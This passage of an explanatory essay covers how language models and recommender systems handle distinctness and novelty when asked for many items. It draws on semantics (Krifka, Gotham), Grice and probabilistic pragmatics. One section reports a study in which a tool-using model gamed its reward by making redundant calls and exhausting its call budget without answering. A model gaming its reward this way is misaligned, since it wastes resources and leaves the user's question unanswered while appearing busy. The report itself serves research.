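# How AI systems infer that a request for many things means many different and new things

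## What a request for many things leaves unsaid

People often make counting-style requests, which ask for a quantity of things of one kind, such as twenty names for a bakery, ten jokes, or as many bugs as a reviewer can find in a program. The wording usually states only the kind and the quantity. Yet someone who asks for twenty bakery names wants twenty different names, and has little use for names already thought of. A friend would understand both points without being told. Search engines, recommender systems and language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have to infer them by other means, and don't always succeed.

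Suppose a woman about to open a bakery asks a language model for twenty names. She has already thought of Rise and Shine, Daily Bread and Flour Power. The model returns twenty lines.

| What came back | Lines | Distinct strings | Distinct ideas | New to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise & Shine (twice), Rise & Shine Bakery, The Rise & Shine Bakehouse | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Daily Bread (twice), Our Daily Bread, The Daily Bread Co. | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
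| Flour Power (twice), Flour Power Bakery | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Golden Crust, The Golden Crust | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All You Knead, Proof, Crumb, Butter Lane, The Corner Oven, Second Breakfast, Four O'Clock Start | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 11 | 8 |

She got twenty names if she counts every line, but only seventeen if she deletes exact copies. If she counts near-identical names such as Golden Crust and The Golden Crust as one choice, she has eleven, and eight of those are names she didn't already have.

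None of these answers is wrong. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, a 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a smaller version of the puzzle, a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts word types and four if one counts tokens, the separate inscriptions on the paper, and both answers are correct. The philosopher C.S. Peirce introduced the two terms in 1906 by observing that a page with twenty occurrences of "the" has twenty words on it, though English has only one word "the".

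The bakery owner asked for twenty names, whereas nobody asked for a note of four words, so each count of the names also gives a shortfall, of zero, three, nine or twelve. She would probably say twelve, or nine on a more generous count.

A request for many things leaves two requirements unstated, distinctness and novelty. Distinctness means that no two items in the answer count as the same. Novelty means that an item is not already known, either to the asker or to the world. Both depend on the grain, the level at which two items count as the same. For the bakery, the useful grain is the idea. For ten nearby restaurants, it is the individual restaurant, because one restaurant listed under two spellings is still one place to eat. For a list of last year's accidents on a road, it is the event, because two newspapers may report the same crash. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) chose a grain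 based on usefulness for *NOVELTYBENCH*, a test of variety in language models. They count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. By that rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same story.

Users can type "no repeats, please", but *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, asks the model to infer some of what they leave out. It says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" but may want several. It also lists "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out the final goal. Distinctness fits that description well. If asked what she wanted in a name, the bakery owner would say short, warm and easy to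 spell, but she wouldn't think to add that the fourth name should differ from the ninth. The constitution states an aim, and experiments are needed to show whether models meet it.

### Different from what?

"Different" and "new" are both comparisons, and the owner's complaint mixes several comparisons together. A name can differ from the other names in the answer, from the names she already has, or from names already in use elsewhere.

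Researchers on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, had to pull these apart early on. Vargas and Castells, in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, wrote in 2011 that diversity concerns how items differ from each other, while novelty concerns how an item differs from what a particular user, or a whole community, has already seen. They also showed that much of the arithmetic can stay the same. In its simplest form, the novelty of an item *i* relative to a reference set *θ* is its average distance from the members of that set:

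nov(*i* | *θ*) = average of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all *j* in *θ*

The formula measures diversity when *θ* is the rest of the recommended list, and novelty for the user when *θ* is the items in the user's history. Because it uses distance, it can also capture degrees of novelty, which a yes-or-no check for "seen before" cannot. A viewer who has never seen *Rocky V*, their example, may still find little new in it. Likewise, the owner who has Flour Power on her list may find little new in Flour Power Bakery.

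These comparisons should be kept apart because they require different information. Anyone can check distinctness from the answer alone. Checking novelty for the owner requires knowing which names she has already considered, which her request did not include. Checking novelty for the world requires a record of existing bakeries, or at least a decent search. An answer can also pass one check and fail another. Twenty different names copied from the owner's notebook would be distinct, but they would be useless to her because she already has them. If the answer repeated one new name twenty times, it would pass the novelty checks but give her only one option.

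The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes a related distinction in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is also H-creative (historically creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Boden treats H-creativity as a special case of P-creativity. Her definition concerns the person who produces the idea, but when someone requests many ideas, they should be new to the person who receives them. A business name that nobody has thought of is, in principle, also new to the owner who asked for it, but a name missing from every business register may still be one she has already thought of.

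What counts as known can also change over time. The preface to *Proceedings of the Workshop on Novelty and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Castells, Wang and colleagues, 2011) describes work on "oblivion", in which a known item may regain some novelty as the user forgets it.

### When repeats are right

It would be easy to conclude that a system should simply never repeat itself. Three requests show why that rule fails.

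Someone who asks for ten rolls of a die wants independent draws, in which earlier results have no influence on later ones, so deliberately avoiding repeats would make the results wrong. Ten rolls of an ordinary six-sided die must include a repeat. Even with a twenty-sided die, ten fair rolls are all different only about 6.5% of the time, and on average they show about eight different numbers.

Suppose someone asks for ten labels reading FRAGILE. The text should be identical on all of them, and a variation such as "Handle with care!" would be a nuisance. The person still wants ten separate labels, one per box, or in Peirce's terms, ten tokens of one type. Microsoft Word has the user choose between identical and different labels. Microsoft's *Create and print a page of identical labels* directs the user to an option named "Full page of the same label", while *Create and print a page of different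 labels* has the user type the contents of each label separately. A person who writes to a language model has no such menu, so the wording of the request has to make clear which kind is wanted.

The hardest of the three is a request for test data that should look like a real log, the running record that a computer system keeps of its own activity. Real logs are extremely repetitive. Most of their lines reuse a template, which is the fixed wording of a message with gaps for details such as a file's identifier. *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques* (2023) traces 11,167,740 lines from HDFS, a system that stores large files across many machines, to just 46 templates, an average of about 243,000 lines each. Whole sequences of templates recur too. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that 98.09% of 575,061 HDFS sessions have exactly the same sequence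 as at least one other session. For 100-line windows of a supercomputer's log the figure is 72.96%, so there is no universal rate of repetition to aim for. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial logs, treats variety as something to match. It compares its logs with real ones from 14 systems on several measures, including template diversity, and reports minor deviations, whereas a log with a new template on every line would deviate greatly.

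An AI system over-applies the inference if it enforces distinctness or novelty when the asker wanted repeats or independent draws. Castells and colleagues report that recommender researchers at their workshop discussed when novelty and diversity are appropriate at all, and suggested that recommending things the user already knows might sometimes be useful.

### How a language model produces a list

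A language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token in this sense being a word or a piece of a word (the term has nothing to do with Peirce's). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the answer. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

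p(*y*) = p(*y*₁) × p(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × p(end | *y*)

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before each draw. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In a simplified case, a single token settles the bakery's name, and the model gives Rise & Shine a probability of 0.6, Daily Bread 0.3 and Crumb 0.1. At temperature 1 these probabilities don't change. At temperature 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at temperature 0.5 about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Two separate draws then agree 46% of the time at temperature 1, 37% at temperature 2 and 65% at temperature 0.5. Raising the temperature makes repeated names less likely but does not prevent them, and high settings make the text less coherent because the program draws unlikely tokens more often at every step.

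The owner can ask the model for twenty names in one answer. It then produces each name with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid similar ones. Or she can ask for one name in each of twenty separate calls, where the model has no access to its other answers. Each call draws from the same distribution, so if that distribution favours Rise & Shine, the collection will too. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate sampling with listing several candidates in one pass and with asking again while earlier answers remained in the context. The last two methods produced more diverse answers of comparable quality.

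Separate calls are nonetheless common. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people inspect the range of a model's answers, routinely sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for that range. Several built datasets by sending a prompt such as "generate me a movie review" many times. Repeats across such calls show the shape of the model's distribution. They aren't evidence that the model misunderstood the user, because a prompt that asks for one name never mentions twenty, and so carries no unstated requirement for the model to infer. Repeats within one answer are better evidence of whether the model understood the request.

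When a model is asked for one die roll per call, its answers don't follow a die's distribution, even though separate calls, like rolls, have no memory of each other. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 standard distributions. With 1,000 separate calls, ten of the eleven models failed the statistical test on every distribution. With all 1,000 numbers in one answer, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median was 7%. The main model in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) returned 7 in 97% of 200 calls for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, the number it returned most often between 1 and 100, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.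 A request for die rolls therefore permits repeats, but the model repeats numbers at the wrong rates, so a model that can run code does better to call a random number generator.

Some of this narrowness comes from post-training. A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that earn high rewards, which are scores assigned by a person, a program or another model. This shifts probability towards answers that scored well. The usual reward is based on each answer alone, so a second copy of a good answer scores as well as the first. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on a few answers and additional samples become near-duplicates.

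### What a score pays for

Suppose a developer wants longer, richer lists and gives the model one point per item during post-training. Twenty copies of Rise & Shine score twenty points. The developer can delete exact copies before counting, but Rise & Shine Bakery, Rise & Shine Bakers and Rise & Shine Baking Co. still get a point each. Counting distinct ideas prevents both problems, provided someone has defined when two names are the same idea and a grader can apply that definition thousands of times.

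A reward can encourage duplicates even if it gives no credit for them. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model learning to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward gave credit for necessary calls and did not penalize extra ones. The model ended up averaging 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed, and about half were repeats. In 97% of attempts, it used all the calls it was allowed without answering the question. Adding a term for precision, the share of calls that were needed, reduced the average to about three calls and the repeats to between 0.6% and 3.9%. The experimenters had left out the usual warm-up training so that faults in the reward would show, so the effect is probably larger than it would be with that training.

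*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) uses a scoring rule that defines when two answers count as the same. The task is to find every object of a given kind in a crowded image. The score matches predictions to real objects one to one, so a second outline around the same object is left unmatched and counts as an error. Training with this score suppressed near-duplicates without any explicit rule against them. This was possible because the images came with a list of the real objects, and no such list exists for bakery names.

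The same problem faces anyone who supervises AI systems by counting what they produce. If a company asks a model for as many security flaws as it can find and receives twenty reports, those may describe eleven flaws, three of which the engineers already knew about. Only eight would be new, so a manager who records "twenty flaws found" would overstate the result by a factor of two and a half. Counting can also overstate agreement between systems. One participant in *Beyond One Output*, who was building a panel of simulated scientific experts, asked what the point of having several was if they all gave the same advice. Similarly, if five separate calls to one model all approve a piece of code, they may amount to little more than one opinion.

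## Working out what the asker wants counted

A manager who receives twenty security reports and records "twenty flaws" has counted the reports rather than the flaws they describe. This mistake is easy to make in English because a number word doesn't fix what is being counted. Linguists have studied this ambiguity for decades, mostly using ships, airline passengers and books as examples. Their work helps separate what the bakery owner stated in her request from what she left the listener to infer.

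### Ships, passengers and meals

In 1990 the linguist Manfred Krifka published the example that most later work discusses: "Four thousand ships passed through the lock last year." This can mean that 4,000 different ships each went through at least once, or that there were 4,000 passages, perhaps by 2,000 ships that each went through twice. An authority that sells annual permits needs the number of ships, while an engineer estimating wear on the gates needs the number of passages. *Genesis of Krifka (1990)* traces the sentence to a hiker's guide to Alsace, which IBM Germany chose in 1986 as a test text for a project on machine understanding of German.

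Krifka's *Counting Configurations* retells a similar puzzle that the philosopher Anil Gupta raised in 1980. National Airlines could serve two million passengers in 1975 without serving two million persons, because one person can be a passenger many times. Gupta attributed the difference to the noun. On his account, a passenger exists only for the length of a flight, so a woman who flies out on Monday and back on Friday is one person and two passengers. But the noun can't be the whole explanation because, as Krifka objects, "two million persons" can also count the same person more than once, although nobody thinks that a person exists only for the length of a flight.

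In 1990 Krifka explained the ambiguity by proposing a silent word next to "four thousand", with one version for counting ships and another for counting passages. Chris Barker pointed out in 1999 that "Four thousand different ships passed through the lock" seems to mean only that there were 4,000 ships. This is a difficulty for Krifka's explanation because "different" belongs with "ships", and it's hard to see how it could remove an ambiguity located in "four thousand".

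Gotham, in *Event-related readings and degrees of difference* (2021), offers an account that handles "different". Its basic objects are stages, where a stage is an individual during some stretch of time. A ship during one half-hour in the lock is a stage, the same ship over the whole of March is a longer stage, and the ship from launch to scrapyard is the longest. To count, a listener takes the stages that fit the noun and also have some property *C*, which the context supplies. The listener then discards any stage that is part of a longer one that also qualifies, and counts the rest. In simplified form, "four thousand ships" requires a set *X* such that

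|*X*| = 4,000, and each *x* in *X* is a longest stage that is a ship and has *C*

where |*X*| is the number of members in the set. If the context adds nothing, every stage has *C*, the longest stages are whole ships, and the listener counts ships. If *C* is the property of passing through the lock, only the half-hours in the lock qualify, and each passage gives a separate stage to count. With 2,000 ships making two passages each, the count is 2,000 in one context and 4,000 in the other. The word "different" makes the listener pick out whole ships before applying *C*. No ship's entire existence consists of one trip through a lock, so the passage reading disappears.

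A sentence can have more than two readings. Gotham considers "50 million passengers were served a hot meal by Ryanair last year". Suppose a man flew with Ryanair twice, and the crew gave him two hot meals on each flight. How much he adds to the total depends on what the listener counts.

| What the listener counts | His contribution | Still possible with "different passengers"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
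| People | 1 | Yes |
| People on flights | 2 | Yes |
| Servings of a meal to a person on a flight | 4 | No |

Adding "different" rules out the count of four and leaves the other two. On Gotham's account, "passenger" can refer either to a person for the length of a flight or to the person as a whole. "Different" selects the longest stage in either case, before the context can narrow it to single servings.

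Even the word "different" leaves open how finely to count. Barker (2010) shows this with a case reported in Gotham's *Individuation and quantification in semantic theory* (2016). An Easyjet employee has a stack of receipts for drinks from two flights and must work out the average spending on alcohol per passenger. The boss asks how many different passengers the receipts correspond to. The employee has to group each person's receipts from each flight, but needn't find out whether anyone was on both flights. The same problem would arise if the bakery owner typed "twenty different names". That should rule out a second "Rise & Shine", but it is less clear whether it rules out "Rise & Shine Bakery", which is a different name in an ordinary sense.

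Barker proposed that the passage reading is available where a person might plausibly fail to recognize two stages as belonging to the same individual, and nobody at the lock remembers every barge. Gotham adds the intuition, which is hard to make precise, as Gotham warns, that the reading is available when keeping track of the individuals doesn't matter. The remark about the lock is about how busy it is, and the lock is just as busy if the same barge keeps coming back.

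Gotham's intuition looks like the better guide for requests. The owner's request and the request for die rolls differ in whether a repeat is useful to the person asking. The owner can easily recognize a second Rise & Shine, as can a program that compares strings, but has no use for it. The person asking for die rolls can recognize a second six just as easily and still wants it in the list.

### Outfits and books

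A request for ideas concerns things that may never exist. Krifka's *Counting Configurations* deals with a case of this kind. Three shirts and four pairs of pants make twelve outfits, but they can't dress twelve people, because only three of the outfits can exist at once. The count of twelve is still correct, even though no one could ever line up all twelve outfits and count them.

Krifka's solution is to treat an outfit as a function. The function returns a particular shirt and a particular pair of pants for each time or possible situation in which they make up an outfit, and it is undefined elsewhere. Counting outfits means counting these functions, and there are twelve even when all seven garments are in the wash.

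Each of the twenty bakery names, like each outfit, is a possible choice, and she will probably use only one name. Listing Daily Bread twice doesn't give her another choice, just as wearing the same shirt and pants again on Friday doesn't make a thirteenth outfit.

People can still count the occasions. Krifka's example uses a tangram, a puzzle whose seven flat pieces combine into many shapes. We can say without contradiction that John has made many figures with his tangram set but nearly always makes the same one, the ice-skater. In that sense, a model that prints Rise & Shine twenty times has produced twenty names. Krifka notes that "different" excludes this way of counting, and that the word occurs naturally in sentences about outfits and figures, where what counts as the same matters more than usual.

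Krifka also acknowledges that a theory of counting can't always determine whether something is one thing or two. Suppose a court declares an announced strike illegal, and the workers announce another with similar goals and methods. For Krifka, whether that makes one strike or two depends on the meaning of "strike", and no abstract principle will settle it. Formal semantics describes only the general structure of what people count, so it can't determine whether Golden Crust and The Golden Crust are one name.

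Sometimes the rest of the sentence determines what counts as one item. Noam Chomsky described a library with two copies of *War and Peace*. Peter borrows one and John borrows the other. They have borrowed the same book if "book" means the work, and different books if it means the physical volume. Gotham's 2016 talk shows how the surrounding words lead a listener to favour one count over the other.

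| What Peter picked up | "Peter picked up three books" | "There are three books written by Tolstoy" | "Peter picked up three books written by Tolstoy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of *War and Peace* | True | False | False |
| One volume with three novellas by Tolstoy | False | True | False |

The middle column assumes these are the only books around. Only physical objects can be picked up, so we count volumes for "picked up". Tolstoy wrote texts, so we count works for "written by Tolstoy". A sentence with both phrases requires three books that differ both as volumes and as works, and neither pile has three such books.

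Requests often include a verb that indicates whether to count works or copies. Ten books for a reading group to discuss should be ten different works, but ten copies of one novel would do for raising a projector to the right height. Other verbs fit either count. Gotham notes that someone who has read every book in the library may have read every copy or only one copy of each work. "Twenty names for my bakery" also has no verb as specific as "pick up", so the listener has to rely on what the names are for.

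### Is distinctness implied or stated?

The work on counting suggests that distinctness is only partly an implicature (something the owner conveyed without saying it).

In the formulas that Krifka and Gotham use, a number word gives the size of a set. A set can't contain the same member twice, so {Daily Bread, Daily Bread} has one member. Someone who supplies nineteen different names and then repeats one has therefore supplied a set of nineteen names, not twenty. The same rule applies when people count passages. A lock-keeper who logs one passage twice has made a mistake, and can't explain it by saying that the same ship came back, because it didn't. Other theories of the ships sentence count different things, such as events, or pairs of a ship and a passage, but none lets a speaker count the same thing twice. The philosopher Peter Geach argued more generally in 1962 that nobody can count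 things of some kind without knowing whether this one is the same as one already counted.

If number words give the sizes of sets, "twenty names" literally means twenty things that are distinct in some way, and the listener has to infer only what counts as distinct. Twenty identical lines meet the literal request if each written copy counts separately, which is the right way to count for someone who wants labels reading FRAGILE. The owner who asked for names wants the listener to count ideas, but doesn't say so.

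People who say "twenty different names" seem to mean something by "different", even though the number alone already counts distinct things. Both readings of the ships sentence involve 4,000 distinct things, yet adding "different" rules out one reading. The word excludes some of the finer grains that the bare number allows.

Choosing the grain may not be a matter of implicature at all. The philosopher H. P. Grice, who introduced the term, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, but even what is said takes some working out. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) uses the example "He is in the grip of a vice", which may concern a bad habit or a workshop tool. A listener who doesn't know which one the speaker means doesn't fully know what the speaker has said. Choosing between names as lines and names as ideas looks like the same kind of choice. If so, a model that returns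 Rise & Shine four times has failed to do what the owner asked, not just missed a hint.

Novelty, by contrast, is not part of the request's literal meaning. Nothing in "twenty" or "names" excludes Flour Power, which is a name and would suit a bakery, and none of the formulas refers to what the asker already has. Gotham's property *C* comes closest, because it can also narrow down the group that a speaker is talking about. "Most ships passed through the lock at night" may concern all ships, only the ships that used the lock, or the passages. In the same way, *C* could restrict "names" to those the owner hasn't considered. But the context would be supplying that restriction, and the listener would still have to work it out.

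### How a listener gets to "new to me"

Grice's explanation of how listeners do this starts from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative. His cooperative principle tells each participant to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. More specific rules, which he called maxims, fall into four categories:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
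- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice stated the maxims as if the aim of talk were to exchange information. He acknowledged that this was too narrow and that the maxims had to cover attempts to direct what other people do, such as requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates his idea with a request. When someone asks "Could you close the door?", the hearer usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes".

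Grice also applied the maxims to practical help. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. The example shows that a request for several things isn't always a request for different things, since the four screws should probably be identical. The helper can use the maxim of Quantity to get the number right, but has to know something about cars to see that the screws should match.

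Grice gave a general pattern for working out an implicature. Applied to the bakery, it runs as follows.

1. The owner has asked for twenty names for her bakery.
2. The listener has no reason to think that she is being uncooperative or asking idly.
3. She wants a wider choice before she settles on a name. A name she already has doesn't widen the choice, and it costs her time to read.
4. Her request therefore makes good sense only if she wants names she doesn't already have.
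5. She can expect the listener to see this, and she has done nothing to prevent the listener from thinking it.
6. So she has implicated that the names should be new to her.

Most of these steps would be the same for any request, but the third depends on knowing why people ask for names. A teacher who asks a pupil for ten causes of the First World War already knows all ten, and wants them to be distinct but not novel. Someone who asks for twenty songs for a wedding party may want familiar ones, because guests like to dance to songs they know.

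One of Grice's examples shows the same dependence on background knowledge. If a man says that he went into a house yesterday and found a tortoise inside the front door, his hearers will be surprised to learn later that the house was his own, because they would expect him to have said so. Yet a man who says "I broke a finger yesterday" normally means his own finger. Hearers draw opposite conclusions from "a" in the two sentences because of what they know about houses and fingers.

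The maxims also apply to whoever answers the request. The owner learns nothing from a second copy of Daily Bread, so a twenty-line answer that contains one is less informative than she needs. This gives the listener a reason to count ideas that doesn't depend on any theory of number words. It also explains why repeats are acceptable in a list of die rolls, where a second six is informative because it reports the result of another roll.

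The reasoning could also fail outside the third step. Grice held that the hearer relies on the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and that both parties must have access to all of these and know that they do. The model can't see the owner's notebook, so it would have to ask for her list or avoid the most obvious names, assuming she has already thought of them.

The reasoning also doesn't settle exactly what "new" means. Grice held that when several explanations would make sense of what someone said, the implicature is an open-ended "this or that or something similar". The owner may not have decided whether a name must be new only to her or also to the town.

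### "Repeats are fine"

Grice observed that a speaker can cancel a conversational implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker's wording might suggest that they doubt whether they see something red. The speaker can remove that suggestion by adding that they didn't mean to imply this, and what they said remains true.

Novelty passes this test easily. The owner can write, "Give me twenty names, and don't worry about whether I've already thought of them," without contradicting herself or changing the number. The listener drops the requirement that the names be new to her.

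Someone who says "Give me twenty names; repeats are fine" still expects twenty of something, perhaps twenty lines or twenty separate draws from the model. A single line that she reads twenty times won't do. Allowing repeats changes what she wants counted from names to lines, and the lines must still be distinct from each other. Her request is coherent, but it doesn't show that distinctness is also a hint she can cancel rather than part of the literal meaning. To cancel distinctness entirely, she would have to say that there needn't be twenty of anything, which would withdraw the number itself.

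The test therefore can't show by itself that something was an implicature. Extra words can also resolve an ambiguity, as when someone says "He is in the grip of a vice" and adds "the kind in a workshop". "Repeats are fine" seems to resolve an ambiguity about the grain in the same way.

Context alone can cancel an implicature. "Give me twenty names" doesn't imply that the names should be new when the speaker is a clerk checking that a list of existing bakeries is complete.

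Rewording a request usually doesn't change what it implies. Grice noted that a speaker generally can't avoid an implicature by saying the same thing in other words, unless the implicature depended on the manner of speaking. "Suggest twenty names", "I need twenty options for what to call my bakery" and "What are twenty things I could call it?" all convey that the names should be new to the asker. They share a purpose, and the implicature depends more on that purpose than on the phrasing.

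### Putting numbers on the inference

Grice's pattern leads to a conclusion but doesn't measure how confident the listener should be in it. Researchers who test whether language models draw implicatures often need such a measure, and so does a system choosing between two plausible readings. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses the reasoning as probabilities.

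The model has three parts. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words by considering how the literal listener would interpret them. A pragmatic listener then infers what the speaker wants to convey, *s*, from the speaker's words, *u*. The prior, P(*s*), is the probability of *s* before anyone speaks.

Literal listener: L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ [*u* is true of *s*] × P(*s*)

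Speaker: S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(*α* × (log L₀(*s* | *u*) − cost(*u*)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *s*) × P(*s*)

The sign ∝ means rescaling the results to sum to 1, and the square brackets equal 1 if the words are true and 0 if they are false. The logarithm in the speaker's formula measures how informative the words are. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains that words are more informative when they lead the literal listener to put more probability on what the speaker means. The cost is the effort of saying the words, which *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) sets at a fixed amount per word. The number *α* represents how reliably the speaker picks the best option. *Colors in Context* (2017) points out that the more reliable the speaker is, the more the listener can conclude from the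 speaker not choosing some other word.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses Frank and Goodman's example of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word, and says "blue". A literal listener gives the two blue objects a probability of 0.5 each. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. With *α* = 1, equal priors and no penalty on any word, that speaker says "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. If *α* is 4, the probability rises to about 0.89.

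The same arithmetic gives a bad answer if it is applied carelessly to the bakery. Suppose an asker either wants different items or accepts repeats, and can say either "twenty names" or "twenty different names". The first request fits both kinds of asker, while the second fits only one who wants different items. With equal priors, *α* = 1 and no penalty for the longer request, an asker who wants different items says "different" two-thirds of the time. A listener who hears only "twenty names" therefore assigns a probability of 0.25 to the asker wanting different ones, because an asker who wanted them would probably have said so.

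The same reasoning correctly favoured the blue square, but it fails in the bakery case because its inputs are wrong. People don't say "different" when the listener will assume it anyway, and the two kinds of asker are far from equally common among people naming a bakery.

### A simpler calculation

A simpler example makes the role of each input easier to see. Suppose that an asker who wants different items says "different" 20% of the time, and that an asker who accepts repeats never does. These figures are invented for illustration. Before reading the exact words, a listener who knows about bakeries gives a probability of 0.95 that someone who asks for names wants different ones. The request then arrives without the word "different". By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

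(0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.76 / 0.81 ≈ 0.94

For ten rolls of a die, the listener might start with a probability of only 0.02 that the asker wants ten different results. The same calculation gives

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.016 / 0.996 ≈ 0.016

The absence of "different" lowers the probability of distinctness only slightly in both cases. The two requests are worded almost identically, and the listener ends up at 0.94 for one and 0.016 for the other because it started with roughly those probabilities.

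The result doesn't depend much on the 20%. The table uses several values for that figure and gives the probability that the asker wants different items when the request doesn't include the word "different". The middle row is for a request whose purpose is unclear, such as twenty customer names for testing a database. A tester might want twenty different names, or a few repeats to see whether the software can handle two customers with the same name.

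| Request | Prior | If 20% would say "different" | If 50% would | If 90% would |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names for a bakery | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Customer names for a test | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Rolls of a die | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The bakery figure would fall below one half only if about 95% of the people who want different names said so explicitly. The exact wording matters most in the middle row, where the listener knows least about the purpose.

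The full Rational Speech Acts model suggests correcting the simple example's use of the same 20% for both bakeries and dice. In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), the literal listener already takes the prior into account, as in the formula above, so speakers have less reason to state what the listener would guess anyway. Suppose that *α* = 1 and the cost of saying "different" is about 1.44, so that 20% of bakery askers who want different names use the word. At that same cost, an asker who wants ten rolls of a die with no repeats will say so about 92% of the time, because the listener would otherwise almost certainly misunderstand. Not saying so is therefore much stronger evidence with dice, and lowers the probability that the asker wants no repeats from 0.02 to about 0.0016. This fits ordinary experience, since people say "no repeats" when they draw raffle numbers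 with a random number generator but seldom when they ask a friend for ideas.

So the inference depends mostly on the prior, which is mainly knowledge of purposes. None of the formulas provides that knowledge. A listener has to know already that an owner will choose one name from the list, that a die is useful because nobody controls the result, and that a label goes on a box.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) note in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* that researchers who build such models commonly write out by hand the possible meanings and the other things a speaker might have said, which limits a model to a few prepared situations. The bakery calculation has this limitation because it allows for only two kinds of asker. A real listener would also have to consider an owner who wants different strings but doesn't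 mind similar ideas, and one who wants a few variations on a name she already likes.

Tsvilodub and colleagues had language models generate the alternatives and assess them, while fixed rules carried out the remaining steps of the reasoning. They tested this on three tasks: describing an object so that a listener can pick it out, interpreting an unusual choice of words, and working out Gricean implicatures. The models were good at proposing alternatives but less consistent at assessing them, doing better on intuitive questions than on measures taken from linguistic theory. This is mildly encouraging for requests that ask for many items, because whether a bakery owner would be happy with the same name twice is an intuitive question. However, the experiments used simple prompts and didn't test such requests.

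Even when a model's probability is accurate, the best response also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. A bakery owner who gets a repeated name will see the repeat and can ask for another, but someone who gets a list of die rolls with the repeats wrongly removed may use it without noticing that anything is wrong. For the customer names, where the probability is near one half, the model could ask whether the tester wants any repeats.

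## Deciding whether two items are the same

A model may work out that the bakery owner wants different names and still give her four versions of Rise & Shine, because it treats each version as a different name. Anyone who grades the answer also has to decide whether two names count as the same. Programs do this in several ways, from comparing characters to asking another language model, and these methods give different results for the twenty items on her list.

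### Comparing the words

The simplest test is exact match, which counts two items as the same only if their characters are identical. The owner's list has 17 different names by this test, six more than she would count.

Exact match works well when every answer is a single word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. A program then removed capitals and punctuation, kept only the last word of any longer reply, merged plurals with singulars, and used a hand-checked table of variants so that "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" counted as the same answer. These rules suit trees and dinosaurs but not shop names. Keeping the last word correctly reduces "A common color is blue" to "blue", but it would also reduce both Rise & Shine Bakery and Flour Power Bakery to "bakery" and count them as the same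 item.

The owner could write her own rules. A program that ignores "the", "our", "co.", "bakery" and "bakehouse" finds exactly eleven different names. But she can only write those rules after reading the list, and the next list may contain variants the rules miss, such as Golden Crusts, or Rise and Shine with "and" spelled out.

A more flexible test measures how many words two items share. A common version divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both items, then subtracts the result from 1. The score ranges from 0 for identical wording to 1 for no shared words. The table shows this score for some names from the list and two invented ones, The Upper Crust and Crusts of Gold.

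| Pair | Same idea? | Word distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Crust, The Golden Crust | Yes | 0.33 |
| The Golden Crust, The Upper Crust | No | 0.50 |
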